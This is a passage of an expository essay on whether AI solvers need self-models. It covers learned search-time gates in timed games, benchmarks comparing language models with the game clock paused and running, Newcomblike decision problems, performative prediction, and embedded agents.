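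Under the fallback rule, the gate's expected score in Speed Hex was 0.58, where 0.5 is an even result. The best fixed budget scored 0.43 and the best hand-written rule 0.46. In Speed Go, the gate scored 0.59, the best fixed budget 0.51, and the best hand-written rule, which concentrates search in the middle of the game, 0.50. These scores are averages over five clock settings, from 300 to 4,100 ticks. At 300 ticks the gate mostly chose the shortest search, and at 4,100 it spread its choices much more evenly.

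### Thinking while the pieces fall

Muppidi and colleagues also tested dynamic games, including a version of Tetris in which the piece keeps falling while the program searches. The planner runs 32 simulations per frame, and the gate sets the length of the search at one to four frames. The game requires an action in every frame, so the planner's network supplies quick moves without search until the last frame, when the program plays the move that the search found.

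The gate scored 45.6, while the best fixed budget, three frames, scored 27.6. The gate reacted at once when the board was nearly empty and usually searched for two or four frames when it was crowded. It never used three frames. The gains were smaller in Pac-Man and Snake, at about 10 and 11 percent.

The search in Tetris contains a more explicit self-model than the gate does. It has to find a good move for the board as it will be when the search ends, so it simulates the quick moves that the program's own network will make in the meantime, including its mistakes. A simpler version of the search assumed that the piece would fall without being steered. This would be accurate for a program that did nothing while it searched, but such a program would give up control of the piece for up to three frames.

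The best search time also depends on the hardware. Muppidi and colleagues ran the games on one graphics processor and the search on another, without retraining the gate. With the slowest of three processor models, Tetris searches missed 0.05 percent of their deadlines at 8 frames per second and 51 percent at 12. The gate had learned its choices on the assumption that the planner could complete 32 simulations per frame, and that speed is a property of the solver rather than the game.

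### Does the gate model the planner or the game?

For a clock game, let b be the board, t the time left and k the number of simulations. The planner picks move m with probability π_k(m | b). The value of choosing k is then

Q(b, t, k) = Σ_m π_k(m | b) V(b after m, t − k)

where V is the expected result from the new board with the remaining time. More search improves the choice of m but leaves less time for later moves.

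The gate is arguably a self-model because π_k describes its own planner. Suppose two critical positions are coming up, and the clock allows only one long search. In position A, the planner finds the right move 60 percent of the time with a short search and 90 percent with a long one. In position B, it does so 85 percent of the time with a short search and 90 percent with a long one. Searching longer in A gives a 76.5 percent chance of getting both right, while searching longer in B gives only 54 percent. A planner with the opposite strengths should save the long search for B. The rules, boards and clock are the same for both planners, so a gate that chooses well must have learned something about its own planner.

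On the other hand, the task becomes an ordinary Markov decision process again once the clock is part of the state. For the whole solver, an action is a move together with the time it took:

(b, t) → (b after m, t − k)

Any program that plays move m after k ticks reaches the same state. Programs differ only in which moves they can find in that time. A program that could look up perfect moves almost instantly would have no use for a gate, so the clock wouldn't make a self-model any more useful to it.

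One can also treat the planner as part of the gate's environment, as Muppidi and colleagues do in their mathematics. Each search time is then an action with its own transition probabilities, which don't depend on the gate's policy. In this view, the gate has learned how its environment works, much as Sutton and Barto's robot might learn how long its battery lasts.

Whether the gate is a self-model therefore depends on what the solver includes. Here the solver is the program that produces the move, including both the gate and the planner. The gate is a small self-model because it estimates the value of more search by the program's own planner, but it doesn't represent the program as a thing in the world.

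Some of what the gate learned is about the game itself. Muppidi and colleagues blanked out one input at a time in the trained gates for Tetris, Pac-Man and Snake. Blanking the planner's estimate of the result hardly mattered. In Tetris the average score stayed at 44.0, but it fell to 33.2 without the planner's internal features and to 34.4 without the board. Those features also mainly describe the board, so the gate may use them to recognize positions that are difficult for any player. But blanking inputs can't remove what the gate learned about the planner during training, because that is stored in the gate's weights.

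### The same models with the clock paused and running

Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, measured how much slow thinking hurts performance. They had language models play six types of video game, once with the game paused while the model responded and once with it running. The tasks and instructions were otherwise the same. Scores, from 0 to 100, measure progress towards a target in each game.

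| Model | Average response time, game running | Score, game paused | Score, game running |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 19 seconds | 43.9 | 1.5 |
| Jev | 0.5 seconds | 28.3 | 13.5 |

GPT-6.1-sol reasons before it answers, while Jev only scores a list of options. Pausing the game reverses their ranking. Even a response in under a second can be too slow. In one game of Snake, a model chose to turn left, which was safe when it saw the board. The response took 824 milliseconds, but the snake moved every 667 milliseconds, so it turned one square too late, which led to a fatal collision.

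Pan and colleagues then had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures between games and write instructions for it. Jev's average score with the game running rose to 24.2. Some of the instructions were about allowing for the delay before Jev's actions took effect, which amounts to a self-model in plain English, but most were about the games, such as keeping an escape route in Snake. The same instructions raised the score of another model, StartLux 4B, from 12.2 to 25.1, which means much of their value can't have come from describing Jev in particular.

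*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found similar drops on 50 game and web tasks. Claude Opus 5 completed 70 percent with the clock paused and 14 percent with it running, and Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 70 to 24 percent. Higher reasoning effort helped all six models in this comparison when the clock was paused. With the clock running, higher effort cut GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 16 to 8 percent.

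A model can have correct information about its time limit and still misjudge its own speed. In one of Tang and colleagues' tasks, a game of five in a row, Gemini 3.8 Flash's reasoning included the ten-second limit for its move, but the model kept rechecking the coordinates and took 12.5 seconds. It didn't adjust its reasoning to how long that reasoning was taking. However, a program around the model could have forced a move after nine seconds, even if the model had no information about its own speed.

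### How far a fixed limit goes

*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed limit on thinking time with learned control of it. The researchers trained a small language model to play Frogger, in which a frog has to cross several lanes of traffic. The cars move each time the model has generated a certain number of tokens, so fewer tokens per step means a faster game. One version trained without a clock. Another had a fixed token budget and had to act at every step. The third trained under the clock and could let steps pass while it reasoned. The table gives each version's win rate on a task it hadn't trained on.

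| Tokens per step | Trained without a clock | Fixed budget | Trained under the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 49.2 | 97.2 | 94.6 |
| 200 | 8.0 | 27.8 | 91.8 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 27.3 | 88.3 |
| 50 | 0.0 | 24.2 | 69.3 |

The version trained without a clock lost only because cars hit the frog while the model was still reasoning. At 400 tokens per step, the fixed budget did slightly better than learning when to stop. At 200 tokens or fewer, the fixed budget usually allowed too little reasoning to find a safe move.

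Self-knowledge isn't the only cause of the large differences at those speeds. The third version could also think for longer than one step, and it received the cars' new positions while it reasoned. In a separate test on Snake at the fastest speed, training under time pressure raised the average reward from 0.02 to 0.55 out of 1, and adding the new positions raised it to 0.60. Speeding the game up gradually during training brought it to 0.85. Most of the improvement came from practice under time pressure, which can teach a model how much time it has to think without giving it an explicit description of itself.

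A solver working under a fixed limit must also be able to give a reasonable answer when it stops. AlphaZero-style search always has a best move so far, but an unfinished chain of reasoning may not contain a move. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a reasoning model scored 0.01 out of 1 when a fixed limit cut it off, compared with 0.39 for a model that gave short answers without extended reasoning.

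Wen and colleagues avoided the choice by running two models in parallel. One reasons for as long as it needs, while the other acts at every step, using the latest position and whatever the first has written so far. The developers set the division of time in advance. At the fastest speed, the pair averaged 0.58 over three games, while the slow model alone scored 0.05. When Schneider and colleagues built the same design from their small model, it performed much worse than learned control, so its success seems to depend on the models and games.

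These results support the view that a self-model is useful but not necessary in timed games. With no self-model, a constant 64 simulations per move scored slightly better than even in Speed Go, and the gate improved on that score by 0.08. Learned control helps much more in a fast game with a slow solver. Even then, developers can sometimes get a reasonable result by choosing a faster solver or dividing the time in advance, although they then need to know how fast the solver is.

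A detailed self-model could even do harm, because consulting it also takes time. Muppidi and colleagues warn that planning how long to plan can paralyze an agent, a well-known problem in metareasoning, or reasoning about one's own reasoning. Their gate avoids this problem because a single pass through a small network takes far less time than a search. A gate that fully simulated the planner's next search could predict its result exactly, but it would take as long as the search itself.

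## Tasks that respond to the solver's policy

Adding the clock to the problem state turns timed chess back into an ordinary Markov decision process. When a task responds to the solver's policy, the state is missing that policy. One can add it too, but the state then contains a description of the solver.

### Why every solver of a closed task has the same best action

Suppose an MDP has finitely many states and actions, and γ, the discount on later rewards, is below 1. Then at least one optimal policy is deterministic, meaning that it always picks the same action in the same state. The values of the states under optimal play satisfy Bellman's optimality equation:

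v*(s) = max_a Σ_{s′,r} p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γ v*(s′)]

A program can solve this by starting with any guess for the values, computing the right-hand side for every state, and repeating with the results as its next guess. Each round multiplies the largest error by γ or less. With γ = 0.9, at most about half a percent of the original error is left after 50 rounds. The program then picks an action that achieves the maximum in each state. Choosing at random between actions can't do better, because an average of their values never exceeds the largest.

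As in the minimax recursion for chess, the solver's own policy appears nowhere in this calculation.

A capable solver in such a task must still have information about its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent's policy alone is enough to work out the environment's transition probabilities. The proof applies to agents that receive goals such as "reach this state, then take that action", with up to n steps in sequence, and achieve every goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability.

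The method is to give the agent either-or goals and see which option it chooses. Suppose somebody wants to know how often pulling a lever opens a door. The agent has to pull the lever ten times, and its first action commits it to opening the door either at most k times or more than k times. A capable agent picks the more likely option. If the agent prefers "more than 6" to "at most 6" but "at most 7" to "more than 7", the door opens about 70 percent of the time.

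For a true probability P, the error of the recovered estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.11 for goals of 51 steps and 0.03 for goals of 501. The result does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because Richens and colleagues construct such an agent that is optimal whatever the transition probabilities are. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method also worked fairly well on agents that failed some goals completely.

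The theorem is about recovering a model of the environment, P(s′ | s, a), from the agent's policy. The model has no term for the agent, so the result neither implies nor rules out that a capable agent has a self-model. The policy contains the information in the environment model, but the proof doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan. Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent observes the whole state and that the transition probabilities are fixed. If those probabilities changed with the agent's policy, there would be no single function to recover.

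### Newcomb's problem

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies Newcomblike decision processes, whose transition and reward functions take the policy π as an extra input.

A self-driving car is an everyday example. A company might compare careful and aggressive driving by choosing between them at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving probably does better. But if the company then makes all its cars careful, people learn that they can cut in front of the cars, and journeys take longer than the experiment suggested. Poker players who bluff too often and negotiators known for giving in have similar problems.

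The name comes from Newcomb's problem. A player may take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the player to take both. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) sets out the two arguments that Robert Nozick gave when he published the problem in 1969. The first favours taking only the opaque box, because people who do so will most likely find it full, while people who take both will most likely find it empty. The second favours taking both, because the contents are already fixed and the transparent box adds $1,000 either way.

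Philosophers still disagree about which argument is right. Bell and colleagues ask a more definite question, namely which policy has the highest expected reward. They also use smaller payoffs. Let p be the probability that the policy takes one box. The predictor reads the policy and fills the opaque box with probability p. A full box is worth 10 and the transparent box 5, so one-boxing has an expected value of 10p and two-boxing 10p + 5. The expected reward of the whole policy is

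p · 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

| p | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing | Expected reward of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

In every row, two-boxing is worth 5 more than one-boxing. The policy's reward still rises with p, so the best policy always takes one box. Bellman's equation fails here, because the optimal policy takes an action worth 10 when another action is worth 15. A solver can't collect the 15 regularly, because the more often it takes both boxes, the less often the predictor fills the opaque box.

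### Death in Damascus

Another part of the MDP theorem fails in a problem called Death in Damascus. A traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and dies if Death is in the same city the next day. Death has already chosen a city by predicting the traveller's policy. Bell and colleagues give survival a reward of 10 and death a reward of 0.

Let q be the probability that the traveller stays. Death then waits in Damascus with probability q and in Aleppo with probability 1 − q. Staying is worth 10(1 − q) and fleeing is worth 10q, so the expected reward is

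q · 10(1 − q) + (1 − q) · 10q = 20q(1 − q)

The value is 0 for a traveller who always stays or always flees. It is highest, at 5, when q = 1/2, so only an even mixture is optimal. In an MDP, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any mixture. Here the mixture does better because Death can read the traveller's probabilities but can't predict the coin flip.

### Why learners end up taking both boxes

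Many reinforcement learners estimate the value of each action in each state from experience and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues call these value-based learners. In Newcomb's problem, such a learner might start by choosing between the two actions with equal probability. It estimates one-boxing at about 5 and two-boxing at about 10, so it takes both boxes more often. The predictor responds by filling the opaque box less often. Both estimates fall, but two-boxing stays 5 ahead, and the learner ends up earning 5 a round instead of 10. It keeps only one number for each action, so it can't represent that its own change in policy lowered both.

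In philosophical decision theory, a policy is ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest value, given that the solver follows that policy. In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable. Bell and colleagues prove the general result that if a value-based learner settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable. The theorem assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate and that it stops choosing actions it considers inferior. A learner that stops trying two-boxing early on could keep one-boxing, but only because it never finds out that two-boxing pays more.

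Ratifiability doesn't always conflict with good performance. In Death in Damascus, the even mixture is both optimal and the only ratifiable policy. In a version where dying in Aleppo is worth 5, the best policy flees with probability 2/3. Learners that choose actions with higher estimated value more often reliably found this policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But learners that choose the action they currently estimate to be best, except for occasional random tries, can't settle on a mixture, and their policies keep changing for as long as they explore.

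A ratifiable policy always exists if transitions and rewards change continuously with the policy, but a learner may never reach it. Bell and colleagues construct a task with three actions whose only ratifiable policy chooses each action with equal probability. They prove that a large class of learners almost surely never settles on any policy in this task.

### Environments that run a copy of the solver

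In *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) built environments that simulate the solver to find out what it would do in situations it hasn't faced. They argue that a solver must consider its own hypothetical behaviour to do well on average across many such environments.

In their Tempting Button environment, the solver moves from room to room, and a quarter of the rooms have a button. In those rooms, the solver earns +1 for pushing the button and −1 for leaving it alone. In a room without a button, its action makes no difference. The environment asks a copy of the solver what it would do if there were a button, and gives the solver −1 if the copy would push it and +1 if not. The average rewards per turn are

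always push: 0.25 · 1 − 0.75 · 1 = −0.5

never push: −0.25 · 1 + 0.75 · 1 = +0.5

Pushing an actual button earns 2 more than leaving it alone, whatever the solver's policy, so always pushing is the only ratifiable policy. The standard learners in the table came much closer to always pushing than to never pushing. Q-learning and DQN are value-based, while A2C and PPO adjust the policy directly but still credit rewards to the actions the learner actually took.

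| Learner | Tempting Button | All 25 environments | All 25, with reality check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.45 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| DQN | −0.47 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| A2C | −0.50 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| PPO | −0.24 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

The last column shows the effect of a modification called a reality check. The modified solver checks that each action in its history is the one it would have taken. If one isn't, it repeats its first action from then on. This never happens in real play, so the check doesn't change the solver's behaviour there. It happens only in some of the simulations, where it makes the solver's hypothetical behaviour simple and the environment's responses easier to predict.

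The reality check is a self-model because it compares a history with the solver's policy. It raised the average scores of all four learners over the whole collection. But by its definition, it should make no difference in Tempting Button, where the simulated history differs from the real one only in the latest observation. All the past actions are therefore genuine, and the check detects no mismatch.

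The collection isn't a demanding test either. A simple rule that takes the first action it hasn't yet been punished for scored 0.76, better than any of the learners, and the reality check lowered its score to 0.71. Alexander and colleagues say the rule succeeded because their environments are simple.

They also ran standard learners on a version of Newcomb's problem, and the learners soon took only one box. This is consistent with Bell and colleagues' theorem because the predictors work differently. Here the predictor is a simulated copy of the solver with the same training and random numbers, so it makes the same choice even when the solver is experimenting. A learner that tries two-boxing therefore always finds the opaque box empty. Bell and colleagues note that if a predictor foresees the action itself with a fixed accuracy, the problem is an ordinary MDP. One-boxing then pays more, and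 a learner can discover this without a self-model. The difficulty arises when the environment responds to the solver's action probabilities and the solver can depart from them on a particular occasion.

A more direct approach is to give the solver the information it lacks. Alexander and Pedersen (2021), in *Pseudo-visibility*, consider guards in a video game who should ignore a player who has drunk a potion, unless the player threatens something important. During training, the environment determines what the guard would do if the player were out of sight, and subtracts a penalty if the guard does anything else. Their add-on computes this hypothetical action and adds it to the guard's observations. The guard then only has to learn that it will be penalised for taking any other action. Alexander and Pedersen argue informally that this should help, but report no experiment. They also prove that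 the environment could supply the same information without changing the actions or rewards. The guard would then benefit from a representation of its own behaviour without having to produce it.

### Choosing policies by their results

Developers can also leave self-representation out of the solver and select policies by how well they perform. In Newcomb's problem, they could test one policy that takes one box with probability 0.2 and another that does so with probability 0.8. The first would average 6 and the second 9, so they would keep the second, and further trials would lead them to a probability of 1. The finished solver is a rule to take one box and contains no information about predictors or itself. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that learners that assign values to whole policies normally settle on the policy with the highest return among those they consider.

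This is the strongest reply to the claim that policy-dependent tasks call for a self-model, but it depends on comparing the returns of whole policies. It is more common to retrain a solver on the data its last version produced, which can produce a different result.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study retraining when forecasts influence what they forecast. If a bank considers a borrower risky, for example, it charges more interest, which makes default more likely. Adapting one of their examples, suppose borrowers come in two equally common types, x = +1 and x = −1. The bank forecasts a default probability of 1/2 + θx, and the true probability is 1/2 + 0.2x + 0.2θx, where the last term is the effect of the forecast. For each new model, the bank fits θ to the defaults that occurred under the old one:

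new θ = 0.2 + 0.2 · old θ

Retraining moves θ from 0 to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, approaching 0.25. That value is stable because retraining no longer changes it, but it isn't optimal. The average squared error is 0.1875 at θ = 0.25 and 0.1833 at θ = 1/3. The more extreme forecasts at θ = 1/3 do better because they make defaults easier to predict, partly by pushing more of the risky borrowers into default.

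Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < c/β

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model. The loss must curve upwards by at least c everywhere, and β limits how quickly its slope can change. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. For example, if the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise, retraining alternates forever between forecasts of 1 and 0, much as MIRI's mapmaker could never draw a correct map. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that even when the conditions hold, retraining reaches the stable point only in the limit, so in practice people stop once the changes are small enough.

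Under similar conditions, the stable point is close to the optimum if the data respond only weakly to the model. In Newcomb's problem the response is strong, and the two are far apart. A stable policy is the best response to the environment it creates, which is nearly the definition of a ratifiable policy. If developers start with a one-boxing solver and retrain it while the box is full, they get a solver that takes both boxes. The predictor then leaves the box empty, but two-boxing is still the better action, so further retraining changes nothing.

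*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends the idea to MDPs that change with the policy in use. In one example, there is a single state with two actions, *a* and *b*. If a policy takes *a* with probability θ, then *a* pays 1/2 − εθ and *b* pays 1/2 + εθ. Always taking *b* is stable and earns 1/2 each time. Taking *a* with probability 1/4 earns 1/2 + ε/8 on average, because occasionally taking *a* raises the reward for *b*. Retraining would move away from this policy, because *b* pays more than *a* when the environment is held fixed.

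A solver can also search for the optimum directly. In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Huang (2025) estimate which way to adjust a policy by measuring the returns of slightly different policies, each in the environment it produces. They prove that this method gets close to the optimum with a reasonable amount of computation, provided the environment responds smoothly and weakly enough to changes in the policy. In Newcomb's problem, policies with p = 0.49 and p = 0.51 would average 7.45 and 7.55, so the search would move towards one-boxing.

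Such comparisons can take a lot of data. Single rewards in that example range from 0 to 15, and it would take about 25,000 rounds with each policy for a difference of 0.1 to be twice its standard error. Larger differences take fewer rounds to detect. The environment also has to respond to each policy during its trial, and in the same way later. The test that switched driving styles every day failed because other drivers had no chance to learn which style they faced.

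### Tasks with only one attempt

Trials don't help if the solver faces a task only once and nobody has tried anything like it, but somebody who foresees the task can still write the answer into the program. A solver with the built-in rule "take one box" does as well in Newcomb's problem as one that understands the predictor, and "never push" is enough in Tempting Button. So a solver can do well on any particular task of this kind without a self-model. A solver that receives only a description of an unfamiliar task, however, has to work out for itself how the environment will respond to its policy.

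Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that can do this for small problems. It goes through a list of candidate policies, predicts how the environment would respond to each, and follows the one with the best guaranteed result. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds $10 or nothing and the transparent box holds $1. A predictor with accuracy α expects one-boxing with probability (1 − α) + p(2α − 1), so the expected reward is

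10[(1 − α) + p(2α − 1)] + (1 − p)

The expected payoff increases with p if α is above 0.55. With α = 0.9 it equals 2 + 7p, so one-boxing earns $9 on average and two-boxing earns $2. The agent chose the best policy at every level of accuracy that Aryal and colleagues tested, and it also handled Death in Damascus. It had nothing to learn, because they had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, but it needed a self-model because the calculation takes its own policy as an input. An agent that compared only the two actions would have taken both boxes.

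Richens and colleagues argue that, in ordinary environments, an animal needs a model of how its world works if it must achieve new goals without repeated attempts, perhaps because failure would kill it. In a policy-dependent world, that model would presumably have to include how the world responds to the animal's own habits, but their theorem doesn't cover that case.

The predictor's method matters too. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026) argues that modestly accurate predictors are feasible today, but that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts. The paper argues that with such a simulation, even a decision theory that considers only the causal effects of a choice recommends taking one box, presumably because participants can't tell whether they are the original or the simulation, and the simulation's choice determines what goes into the box.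 To reason this way, a solver must represent itself as a program that may be running in more than one place, a much richer self-model than that of Aryal and colleagues' agent.

Other agents can be copies of the solver without trying to predict it, as in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Meulemans and colleagues designed idealized agents, which they call embedded, for such cases. These agents use hypotheses about the whole world, including themselves, to predict both their own actions and what they will observe. An embedded agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do.

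Suppose both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent believes with probability w that the other player is its twin, and otherwise expects it to cooperate half the time. Then

cooperating is worth 2w + (1 − w) · 1 = 1 + w

defecting is worth 1w + (1 − w) · 2 = 2 − w

so the agent should cooperate if w is above 1/2. An agent that treats its own choice as independent of the other player's would defect whatever w is.

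Trials could also lead to cooperation if developers changed both twins together, since two cooperators earn more than two defectors. But if developers tested a new version of one twin against an unchanged copy of the other, defection would always look better. To lead to cooperation, a trial has to reproduce the link between the twins, whereas an embedded agent can infer that link from what it knows about them.

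Meulemans and colleagues' guarantees require a grain of truth, meaning that the agent's hypotheses include the true world. This is difficult to satisfy because the true world contains the agent and perhaps others that are predicting it. A program that could predict its own next action by ordinary computation could also do the opposite, which would make the prediction wrong. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues avoid this problem with a reflective oracle in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024). The oracle answers questions about programs that may also consult it, and it can answer at random where it would otherwise face a contradiction. They use it to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. A computer can approximate the oracle to any accuracy, but nobody can tell in general how close a given approximation is. Aryal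 and colleagues' agent avoids the problem because its predictor is a short formula that doesn't depend on how the agent reaches its decision.
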